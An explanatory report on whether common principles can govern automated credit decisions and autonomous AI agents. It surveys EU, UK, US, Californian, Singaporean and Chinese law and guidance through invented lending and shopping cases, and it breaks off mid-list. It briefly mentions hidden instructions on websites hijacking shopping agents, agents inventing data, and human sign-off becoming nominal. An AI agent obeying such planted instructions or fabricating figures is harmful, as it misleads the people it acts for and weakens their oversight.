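# Common principles for automated decisions and autonomous AI agents

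## What is handed over when a machine decides or acts

Lenders, employers and public bodies have long used software to make decisions about people, such as whether an applicant gets a loan. More recently, companies have begun offering AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, such as searching for goods, booking travel, changing records and making payments. In both uses, someone lets a machine exercise a power they hold. Legislators have built up a body of law on automated decisions about people, but agents are covered mostly by guidance, much of it published only in 2026. Whether the same principles can govern both depends on what is handed to the machine in each, which two invented cases help illustrate.

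In case A, a lender uses a statistical model to score every application for a personal loan. The software refuses everyone who scores below a cut-off the lender has set, and no employee opens the file. In case B, one adult in a household connects a shopping agent to the family's payment card and asks it to keep the house supplied. The agent may compare offers, place orders and pay for them.

### The terms

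The refusal in case A is an automated decision, an outcome about a person or case that software produces by applying a rule or model. Data protection law has special rules for solely automated decisions, those in which no person plays a meaningful part.

The software in case B is an AI agent. The term has no settled definition, as acknowledged in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) addresses to organisations that want to deploy agents. An agent is usually described as a system built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the agent pursues it with much less human oversight or help. One of the report's examples, Manus AI, can search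 the web, develop software and buy things online.

Delegation means letting another person or a system exercise one's own power to decide or act. Whoever hands over the power is the delegator, or "principal" in agency law, which deals with people who act for others. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, which may differ from the one that built it. An affected person is anyone whose position the decision or action changes, whether or not they agreed to the delegation. In case A, the lender is both delegator and deployer, and the applicant is the affected person. In case B, the delegator is the adult who set up the agent, the deployer is most naturally the company that runs the service, and the affected persons include the rest of the household and the shops.

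When the lender in case A runs a formula, it delegates a decision in the sense that matters to the applicant. An underwriter once held the power to refuse her, and the software's output now counts as the refusal. *The Start Button Problem* (2025), a paper on human responsibility for what AI systems compute, defines delegation more narrowly, as the transfer of a specific function to a receiver who is typically expected to accept or acknowledge it. It separates this from activation, which means triggering something that cannot run without an outside command. By that standard, the lender has only activated a system. The standard seems too strict here because it would also exclude a shopping agent, which cannot accept an appointment the way an employee can. Under the broader meaning, both cases are delegations.

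Four terms describe a delegation. Scope is the set of decisions and actions that the delegator hands over, with limits on their purpose, amount, number and time. Authority is the legal or organisational power to make a decision or action count, and the source of that power. Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and with how much effort or expense someone can undo the effects. For example, an email is easy to discard as a draft but hard to take back once sent. Answerability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an outcome, answer questions about it and put it right.

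The definition of answerability deliberately mentions only persons and organisations. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as including the transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. That makes sense between two employees, but nobody can collect damages from a shopping agent, so when the delegate is software, the duty to put things right has to rest with a person or organisation.

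### Five differences between the cases

| | Case A: the lender's model | Case B: the household's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the affected person | Decides about the applicant | Acts for the household |
| Form of the work | One output | A chain of steps |
| Instruction | A fixed rule | An open goal |
| Agreement of the person harmed | None | Usually given, though not by sellers |
| Repetition of errors | Across thousands of applicants | Mostly within one household |

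Each row needs some qualification. The scoring model decides about the applicant, but it also works for the lender. The main difference between the two cases is that a household instructs its agent and bears most of the consequences of the agent's mistakes, while the applicant bears the consequences of the model's mistakes without instructing anyone.

The chain of steps in case B matters because each step starts from the result of the one before. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents a stock figure early on, so that later steps reorder far too much or too little. Direct effect on the world does not separate case B from case A, because a loan refusal also takes effect as soon as the software issues it, without anyone acting on it. It is a fair way to tell agents from chatbots, though, and many descriptions of agents stress it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI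 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents it as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) draws the same contrast with chatbots, which often do harm only when a person acts on their output, whereas an agent can itself hack a website.

In *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, a World Economic Forum article, Larsen (2025) distinguishes automation, which means reliably doing what the programmers specified, from autonomy, which involves choosing what to do. The lender's cut-off is a rule, so applying it is automation. The goal "Keep the house supplied" calls for autonomy because it leaves the brand, quantity, seller and timing open. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that a framework that applies identical standards to agents that follow a set workflow and agents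 that act independently will put up needless barriers or leave dangerous gaps in oversight.

In practice the distinction is less sharp. According to IMDA, most agents in companies are hybrids that combine fixed rules with some autonomy. A fixed rule can also produce a different result without anyone changing the rule. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports a credit experiment on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, in which a routine refresh of the model shifted one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to move it across the threshold for a loan.

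The loan applicant in case A did not agree to let software decide on her application and has no delegation to withdraw, whereas a household that lets an agent use its accounts does. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines the right to let software use one's online accounts as revocable and limited in scope. The account holder can end the agent's access, and the agent can do only what the holder could do herself. The agent also remains her representative and does not become a separate customer. Walmart's plans roughly follow this pattern. The retailer announced in October 2026 that customers would be able to register each AI assistant as a separate profile within their account and delete it at any time, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

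Most shoppers are not yet willing to let an AI agent buy things for them unsupervised. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports a survey by Okta, an identity-management company, in which 31% of consumers were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first and 67% were unlikely to. On a somewhat different question, PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that more than half would let an agent search and compare, but only 6% would let one buy on its own.

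The household's agreement does not bind the shops, either. Amazon sued the start-up Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of using an agent to make purchases covertly, and blocked Meta's agent Muse from its site in September 2026. So case B can also affect people and firms that never agreed to it.

Case A looks most dangerous when the decision is repeated, because a badly set cut-off harms every applicant who resembles the first. State Bank of India used AI and digital data to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of small-business loans in the fiscal year 2026, each of up to ₹5 crore (₹50 million), according to Mint's *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of MSME loans* (2026). Even if every borrower had taken the maximum, that would be almost 20,000 loans. The bank reports fewer late payments on loans that went through its rule engine, so there is no sign of a fault in its lending, but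 a fault in the engine could have affected all of those borrowers.

When a household's agent orders the wrong detergent, the mistake affects one household, but agents often have a common origin, so the same flaw can affect many users. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* points out that many agents in one organisation may share the same underlying model, and with it the same weakness. The concern also applies to consumer agents. The Straits Times cites an estimate of more than 10 million downloads for Muse, so a flaw in the way it reads prices would affect many households.

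### Case C: a lender's agent

In case C, the lender replaces its scoring model with an agent. The agent gathers the applicant's bank records and credit file, asks her questions about them, decides whether to lend and issues the terms. Han lists a very similar agent, which retrieves a file, prices the risk and issues credit terms, among the patterns now spreading through finance.

Banks have come some way towards it. At the Dutch bank ING, an agent gathers and checks mortgage documents and explains possible outcomes, and an employee then makes the decision, according to Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process*. Arabian Business' *‘Agentic AI’ takes over credit sanctions role* quotes an executive of Finastra, a banking software company, who says that the digital bank Liv. in the United Arab Emirates grants personal loans of up to AED 200,000 in under three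 seconds. She says an agent approves or declines the application, books the loan and pays out the money with no human involvement, though Finastra has an interest in promoting such stories. A process this fast also leaves no time to question anyone, and may be closer to case A, except that it also pays out money.

Case C combines the two. As in case A, the system decides about an applicant who did not agree to the delegation, and a mistake in its design will recur with other applicants. The agent also works through a chain of steps towards an open goal, as in case B. This combination creates a difficulty that neither simpler case has, because the agent may ask two applicants with the same finances different questions. Their answers feed into the decision, so it is harder to say what rule the lender applied to either of them.

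The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, addresses this overlap in a report on agents. techUK's *New ICO Tech Futures report on agentic AI opportunities and considerations* highlights the report's point that agents can automate much more complex decisions and so trigger the stricter rules on automated decision-making. The ICO lists updating its guidance on those rules among its next steps on agents. A lender that wants to deploy case C therefore has to satisfy both the law on decisions and the guidance on agents, which makes common rules a practical question whatever the merits of the general argument for them.

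The two kinds of agent may also interact. CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* reports that the bank has used AI to cut some lending decisions for smaller companies from weeks to minutes, and is preparing for its agents to deal directly with its clients' agents. The borrower's agent would then answer questions from the bank's agent.

### Autonomy and the range of permitted action

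Ranking these systems by how "autonomous" they are tends to mix two things. Autonomy is how far a system chooses its own steps without human approval. The range of permitted action, which IMDA calls the action-space, depends on the tools a system may use and the permissions attached to them. IMDA illustrates the difference with two versions of a software engineering agent. One has a lot of autonomy but a small range of action. It can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but it cannot change a file or reach an outside system. The other can browse the web and modify files, which gives it a wide range of action, but it has little autonomy because a person must approve each step or the agent must follow a fixed procedure.

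Developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from the rest of its design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) outlines one agent at five levels of autonomy, keeping the model, tools, environment and user request the same. Autonomy also differs from capability, which is how well an agent performs on tests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy nonetheless rely on capability tests, and cites a proposal to measure how much user involvement an agent requests.

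ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States in November 2026, lets shopping agents pay for goods, but the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. CNA's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases* reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set limits on spending, category or time. The agent would then have more autonomy, even though the means of payment would be the same.

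Authority is a separate matter, and the term is confusing because it has both technical and legal senses. IMDA gives "authority" as another name for action-space, and Larsen uses it for permissions and system access. But software permissions determine only what an agent is able to do. Whether the household owes the shop money afterwards depends on authority in the legal sense, and a wrongly configured agent may well be able to place an order that nobody authorised.

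People usually describe human involvement in autonomous systems in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone taking part in the individual case. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) lists this scale among the ways researchers grade the autonomy of AI systems. One product can offer more than one of these levels. Walmart's customers, for example, will be able to approve every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200.

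Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, tries to match decisions to positions on the scale. Quick, standardised and frequent decisions suit the human out of the loop if a mistake does little harm and the context is well defined. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues need a person in or on the loop, and decisions that require high transparency should stay with humans. A small grocery order is easy to place in this scheme, but Case A is harder because its features match different positions on the scale. Loan decisions are frequent and standardised, but a wrong refusal can do real harm. A lender must also explain why it declined a loan, and on Ivanov's criteria that need for transparency might mean leaving the decision entirely to humans.

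A person's place in the loop is also a poor guide to who shapes the outcome. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, draws on the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, held by whoever controls information and initiative. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The ING employee makes the final decision on a mortgage, but works from documents that the agent has gathered and checked. If the agent has misread a payslip, the employee will probably find out only by checking the original.

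## The law on automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble, the automatic refusal of an online credit application, closely matches Case A, in which the lender's software refuses every applicant below a cut-off.

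### GDPR Article 22

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The case is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the dispute. The Court held that Article 22 applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

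The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly because the preamble states that a decision may include a "measure" and because the article also covers acts that significantly affect people without changing their legal position. On this reading, even a number, such as the estimated probability that someone will repay a loan, can be a decision.

Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their health, reliability or economic situation. Credit scoring is a standard example, and nobody in SCHUFA disputed that. Article 22 does not specify how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated. A decision falls outside the article if an employee studies each file and sometimes overrules the software, but probably not if the employee just clicks "confirm" four hundred times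 a day.

A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights or status, as when an authority withdraws a benefit. Loan applicants usually have no right to a loan, so a refusal fits more easily under "similarly significant" effects. In SCHUFA, the Court likewise found that a poor credit score at the very least affects a person significantly.

Where all three elements are present, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The word "right" might suggest that the applicant has to object first, but the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

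- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Even then, a company may not base the decision on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

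A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to the Court, a national law that authorises automated decisions must give people at least the same rights.

The lender in case A would have some trouble with each exception. It has to assess risk before it signs a loan contract, but it may not need to fully automate the assessment. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly, so that an automated decision fails the test if a less intrusive method would work as well. A lender with 200,000 applications a week has a better argument for automation than one with 200, which could hire an underwriter. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the applicant can get a loan only by agreeing. The lender could solve this by offering a human assessment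 to anyone who declines the automated one, but it would then need underwriters. Whether a law authorises the decision depends on the country.

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of people's rights under it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

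### When a credit score is itself the decision

The dispute in SCHUFA began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

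That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score is already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU held that it is, because the score played a determining role. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, even though it knew how the scoring worked. The bank might owe her an explanation but generally would not have the information to give one. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

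A credit agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs its own exception. A German provision on credit scoring was the obvious candidate, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it because it regulates how scores are used, not how they are produced. The CJEU added that a national law cannot authorise scoring that breaks the GDPR's general rules on processing personal data.

This test is awkward because the agency's legal position depends on how its customers behave. If one bank rejects everyone with a low score and another regularly lends to such people after looking at their accounts, the same score may count as a decision at the first bank but only as information at the second. The agency may not know how a particular bank uses its scores.

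In case A the lender runs its own model, so the refusal is the lender's decision under any reading of Article 22. If the lender instead bought its scores from an agency and kept its fixed cut-off, the agency would also be making a decision under that article.

SCHUFA also matters for a lender that tries to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. The Court did not rule on how much the employee must do. But if the employee almost always follows the score, the score still determines the outcome, and the Court's reasoning suggests that it would still count as an automated decision under Article 22 despite the signature.

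### What the company has to explain

The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to an explanation, but Article 22 does not. Article 15 lets people who are subject to automated decisions obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in its February 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information nor sufficiently explained why it could not. When she tried to have the ruling enforced,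 the enforcement court asked the CJEU what exactly the company had to provide.

The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, since most people could not understand it. A full description of every step is not enough either, according to the headnotes in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data.

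Suppose the lender in case A sets its cut-off at 600 points and an applicant scores 585. An unpaid phone bill lowered her score by 25 points. The lender could tell her that without the bill she would have scored 610 and passed. She could then check whether the bill was hers. The full formula would probably be less useful to her, even though it contains more information.

This kind of explanation works best for simple scorecards. In a complex model, several changes might each have raised the applicant's score above 600, such as a higher income, a smaller loan or more time at her address. The lender would have some freedom to choose which to mention, and might prefer one that nobody is likely to dispute.

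Trade secrets no longer justify an outright refusal like the one OQ received. A company that claims its explanation would reveal trade secrets must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

### The United Kingdom's rules since February 2026

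The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The ICO, the UK regulator, has described this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

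The act's part on *Data protection and privacy* defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. As in the EU, the rules cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

Article 22B keeps two restrictions. Organisations may not take significant automated decisions using sensitive data unless they have explicit consent, or have both a substantial public interest and either a contract or legal authority. They also may not take any significant automated decision on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a set of public-interest purposes that the law has approved in advance.

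For all other significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. Article 22D allows the government, with Parliament's approval, to specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. A minister could therefore change which decisions the rules cover without a new act.

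If the lender in case A uses no sensitive data, this change means it no longer has to show that automation is necessary, that the applicant consented or that a law authorises the decision. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using her data. More of the applicant's protection now comes after the refusal, and much of it depends on whether she complains.

The same act uses a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The ordinary test requires meaningful human involvement, but under this one, an analyst who could have stepped in and never did would apparently be enough to take a decision outside the rules on entirely automated decisions.

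#### The ICO's draft guidance

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. Its page on definitions, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), counts a system's output as a decision only if the system evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it applies a simple rule that a human has already set. For example, a lettings platform takes a decision when it analyses someone's rental history and behaviour to assess how risky they are, but a payment terminal that rejects a type of card the shop does not accept is only carrying out the shop's decision.

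Case A has elements of both, since a human set the cut-off but the model evaluates and scores the applicant. It is closer to the lettings platform, and the ICO lists automatic refusal of online credit among its examples of significant effects. A lender that automatically refused everyone who had lived in the country for less than a year would be harder to classify. This simple rule can do as much harm as a bad score, yet the draft seems to leave those applicants without the right to human intervention.

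The draft gives detailed criteria for meaningful human involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take the relevant data into account.

Human review counts only if it happens before the organisation applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked, and designing the system or entering the data does not count as review. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager looks at the records before issuing a warning, so a human is meaningfully involved in the decision. In another, a bank's software raises customers' credit limits in real time and an employee looks at a case only if the customer complains, so the decision is solely automated.

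Organisations seem to struggle with this distinction. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO's research on recruitment found many employers with automated hiring tools were probably taking solely automated decisions, and that several did not know or did not acknowledge it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement human involvement inconsistently. An employer that does not recognise its decisions as solely automated may offer no safeguards, because it believes the rules do not apply.

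A second page of the draft, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, a review that the affected person requests after the decision. The reviewer needs access to all the data the system used and must also consider any new evidence the person submits. The organisation should track the results, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

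The explanation must be about the individual decision. For a loan, the ICO suggests that the applicant might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. Repeating a privacy notice's general description does not meet the duty, as Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* also stresses. The ICO recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points. Organisations must respond to a challenge within one month, or three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests.

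#### Where the guidance and the code stand

The ICO's consultation on the draft ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Mondaq reports that the ICO expected to publish the final version in the summer, but the ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO has meanwhile changed its legal form. The ICO (2026) announced that it would become the Information Commission on 30 September, and it still uses the same initials.

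Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which Mondaq expects to take effect in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so it will carry more weight than guidance. The code may also cover agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO asked organisations in October for evidence on how they manage the data protection risks of agents, and will use the answers in drafting the code.

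### The EU's AI Act and the plan to amend Article 22

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats the uses of AI listed in its Annex III as high-risk. They include evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, except to detect financial fraud. A lender cannot avoid the duties that apply to high-risk systems by having an employee make the final decision. A scoring system that uses only rules written by people may fall outside the act's definition of an AI system, but a model that learns its weights from data is more likely to meet it.

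Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article does not require a person to approve each loan refusal.

Article 26 requires the lender, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. The lender must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. A lender that builds a model for its own use is normally also the provider and takes on the design duties.

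Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must then explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in the procedure. Article 86 goes further than Article 22 in one respect, since the applicant can ask for the explanation even if an underwriter took part in the decision. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so in case A the applicant would probably rely on the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

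These duties were to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force in July, and the new date for the uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to help loan applicants much before December 2027.

Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions to a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would remove the main doubt about the contract exception in case A and put the lender with 200 applications a week in the same position as the one with 200,000. The European Parliament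 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the proposal.

### Credit refusals in the United States

American federal law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, well before machine learning was common in lending. The requirement applies whether an underwriter or a program made the decision, so no one has to establish how much a human contributed.

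Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. For the applicant with 585 points, it would have to name the factors that lowered her score, such as the unpaid bill.

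In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing the circular would not remove it.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice when the lender relied on a credit agency's report. This notice must name the agency, disclose any credit score the lender used and the key factors behind it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors in it. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. SCHUFA made roughly the same argument to OQ, and the CJEU rejected it. This division of labour causes less trouble in the American system because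 the lender must give reasons in any case and the agency must investigate disputed data.

Neither act gives the applicant a right to have a human reconsider her application. She can correct her file and apply again, or sue the lender if it has broken the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology are closer to the European model. The state's privacy agency adopted them in 2025, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

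A business covered by the rules must notify people before it uses the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision about them. It must also let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

The rules list lending among significant decisions, but many loan applicants will benefit little. The California privacy statute behind the rules exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which usually includes the data a bank collects for a consumer loan. So in case A, the applicant in California would mostly depend on the two federal notices.

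### What triggers each set of rules

| Regime | Trigger | Main duties | What the affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Have a contractual need, legal authority or explicit consent; provide safeguards and an explanation | Obtain human intervention, contest the decision, complain or sue |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Inform the person, hear representations, offer human intervention; respect limits on sensitive data | Contest the decision and have a human review it |
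| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Use of a high-risk system, including for credit scoring | Design for oversight, assign trained people, keep logs, inform applicants | Ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output |
| US federal credit law | Refusal of credit, however the lender reached it | Give specific reasons; name the credit agency and disclose the score | Dispute errors in the credit file; sue over breaches of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
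| California's rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Give notice, explain on request, allow an opt-out or appeal | Opt out or appeal to a human, depending on the business |

All of these regimes assume that someone can identify a particular decision. The AI Act relies on this assumption least, because its design and oversight duties apply to the system, but its right to an explanation still applies to a decision. A refusal letter makes the decision easy to identify, as it has a date, a sender and an outcome. The assumption was already hard to apply in SCHUFA, which involved just two steps, a score and a refusal. To keep the applicant protected, the Court had to treat the score as a decision.

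The lender's agent in case C might take thirty steps, including deciding which bank records to request, which question to ask next and whether to treat an unclear answer as a warning sign. The last step produces the refusal, but the fourth may have determined it. The lender could explain the final assessment accurately without mentioning the question that the agent never asked this applicant.

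## Official rules and guidance for AI agents

Singapore and China both issued general frameworks for AI agents in 2026. Data protection authorities have mostly applied the law they already enforce, so they have to fit rules about a single decision to a system that may take thirty steps. Much of this material is advice or policy, so a lender that deploys the agent in case C needs to know which parts it must follow. Its applicants need to know whether any of it protects people who never chose to use an agent.

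### Singapore's framework

IMDA published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions. An organisation should:

- assess the risks of an agent and limit them before deployment;
- make humans meaningfully accountable for it;
- build in technical controls, test the agent and monitor it in use;
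- give users the information and training they need to use it responsibly.

In the framework, risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The harm depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, how much it can change, and how easily someone can reverse those changes. A failure is more likely when the agent has more autonomy, the task or system is more complex, or the agent is exposed to untrusted material such as web pages. Using an outside supplier's agent also adds risk, because the organisation can see less of how the agent works and has less control over it.

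IMDA gives these factors no weights, so two organisations could rate the same agent differently. The household's agent in case B reads the websites of unfamiliar shops, any of which could contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it, but most of its purchases are small. IMDA leaves the company that runs the service to decide whether the overall risk is high or low.

Under the framework, a change may be hard to reverse because the software has no undo function or because the change creates obligations to others, as a contract or a sale does.

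In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, turned these factors into rules for its IT agent. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

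Dayos classes access requests, like password resets, as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw a permission in seconds, but if the agent gives the wrong employee access to a folder of salary data, she can copy the files before the next audit.

#### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA describes four ways of dividing the work between an agent and a person:

- **The agent proposes and the human operates.** The person reviews and approves every action.
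- **The agent and the human collaborate.** The agent needs approval for significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- **The agent operates and the human approves.** The agent asks only at critical steps or after failures, for example before it deletes a database or pays more than a set amount.
- **The agent operates and the human observes.** Nobody approves anything, though someone may audit the agent's actions later.

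The framework does not assign particular uses to these levels. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when the agent behaves unusually. If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should not take it.

The framework lists payments as an example of irreversible actions. Taken literally, that would require the household in case B to approve every purchase, even a bottle of washing-up liquid. The third level avoids this by allowing small payments without approval, and the framework also suggests that users could set their own limits. A spending limit works well for groceries because it caps what the household can lose. A loan refusal involves no payment to limit, so the lender in case C would need another way to decide which cases a person must review.

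IMDA's main example from banking is Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, which uses agents to draft memos on where a customer's wealth comes from. The agents make no credit decisions, and human reviewers must approve the final memo, so the example does not go as far as case C.

#### What a voluntary framework can do

The framework is voluntary, but Singapore's laws still apply to whatever an organisation's agent does. IMDA calls the framework a living document and invites companies to suggest changes.

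IMDA states that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It advises deployers to specify in supplier contracts who is responsible for matters such as security and data protection. It also lists unfair outcomes, including in hiring and awarding grants, among the harms to watch for. The guidance may lead a careful lender to test its agent for bias, but it gives a rejected applicant no right to challenge the decision.

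### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration), the state planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. In the regulator's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official explains that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

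The same official also cites a government target that more than 70% of users adopt agents and other new AI products by 2027. Much of the document is therefore industrial policy. It promotes 19 areas of application, from farming to courts, and encourages agents that help banks assess credit risk, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

Item 6 deals with the authority to decide. It calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

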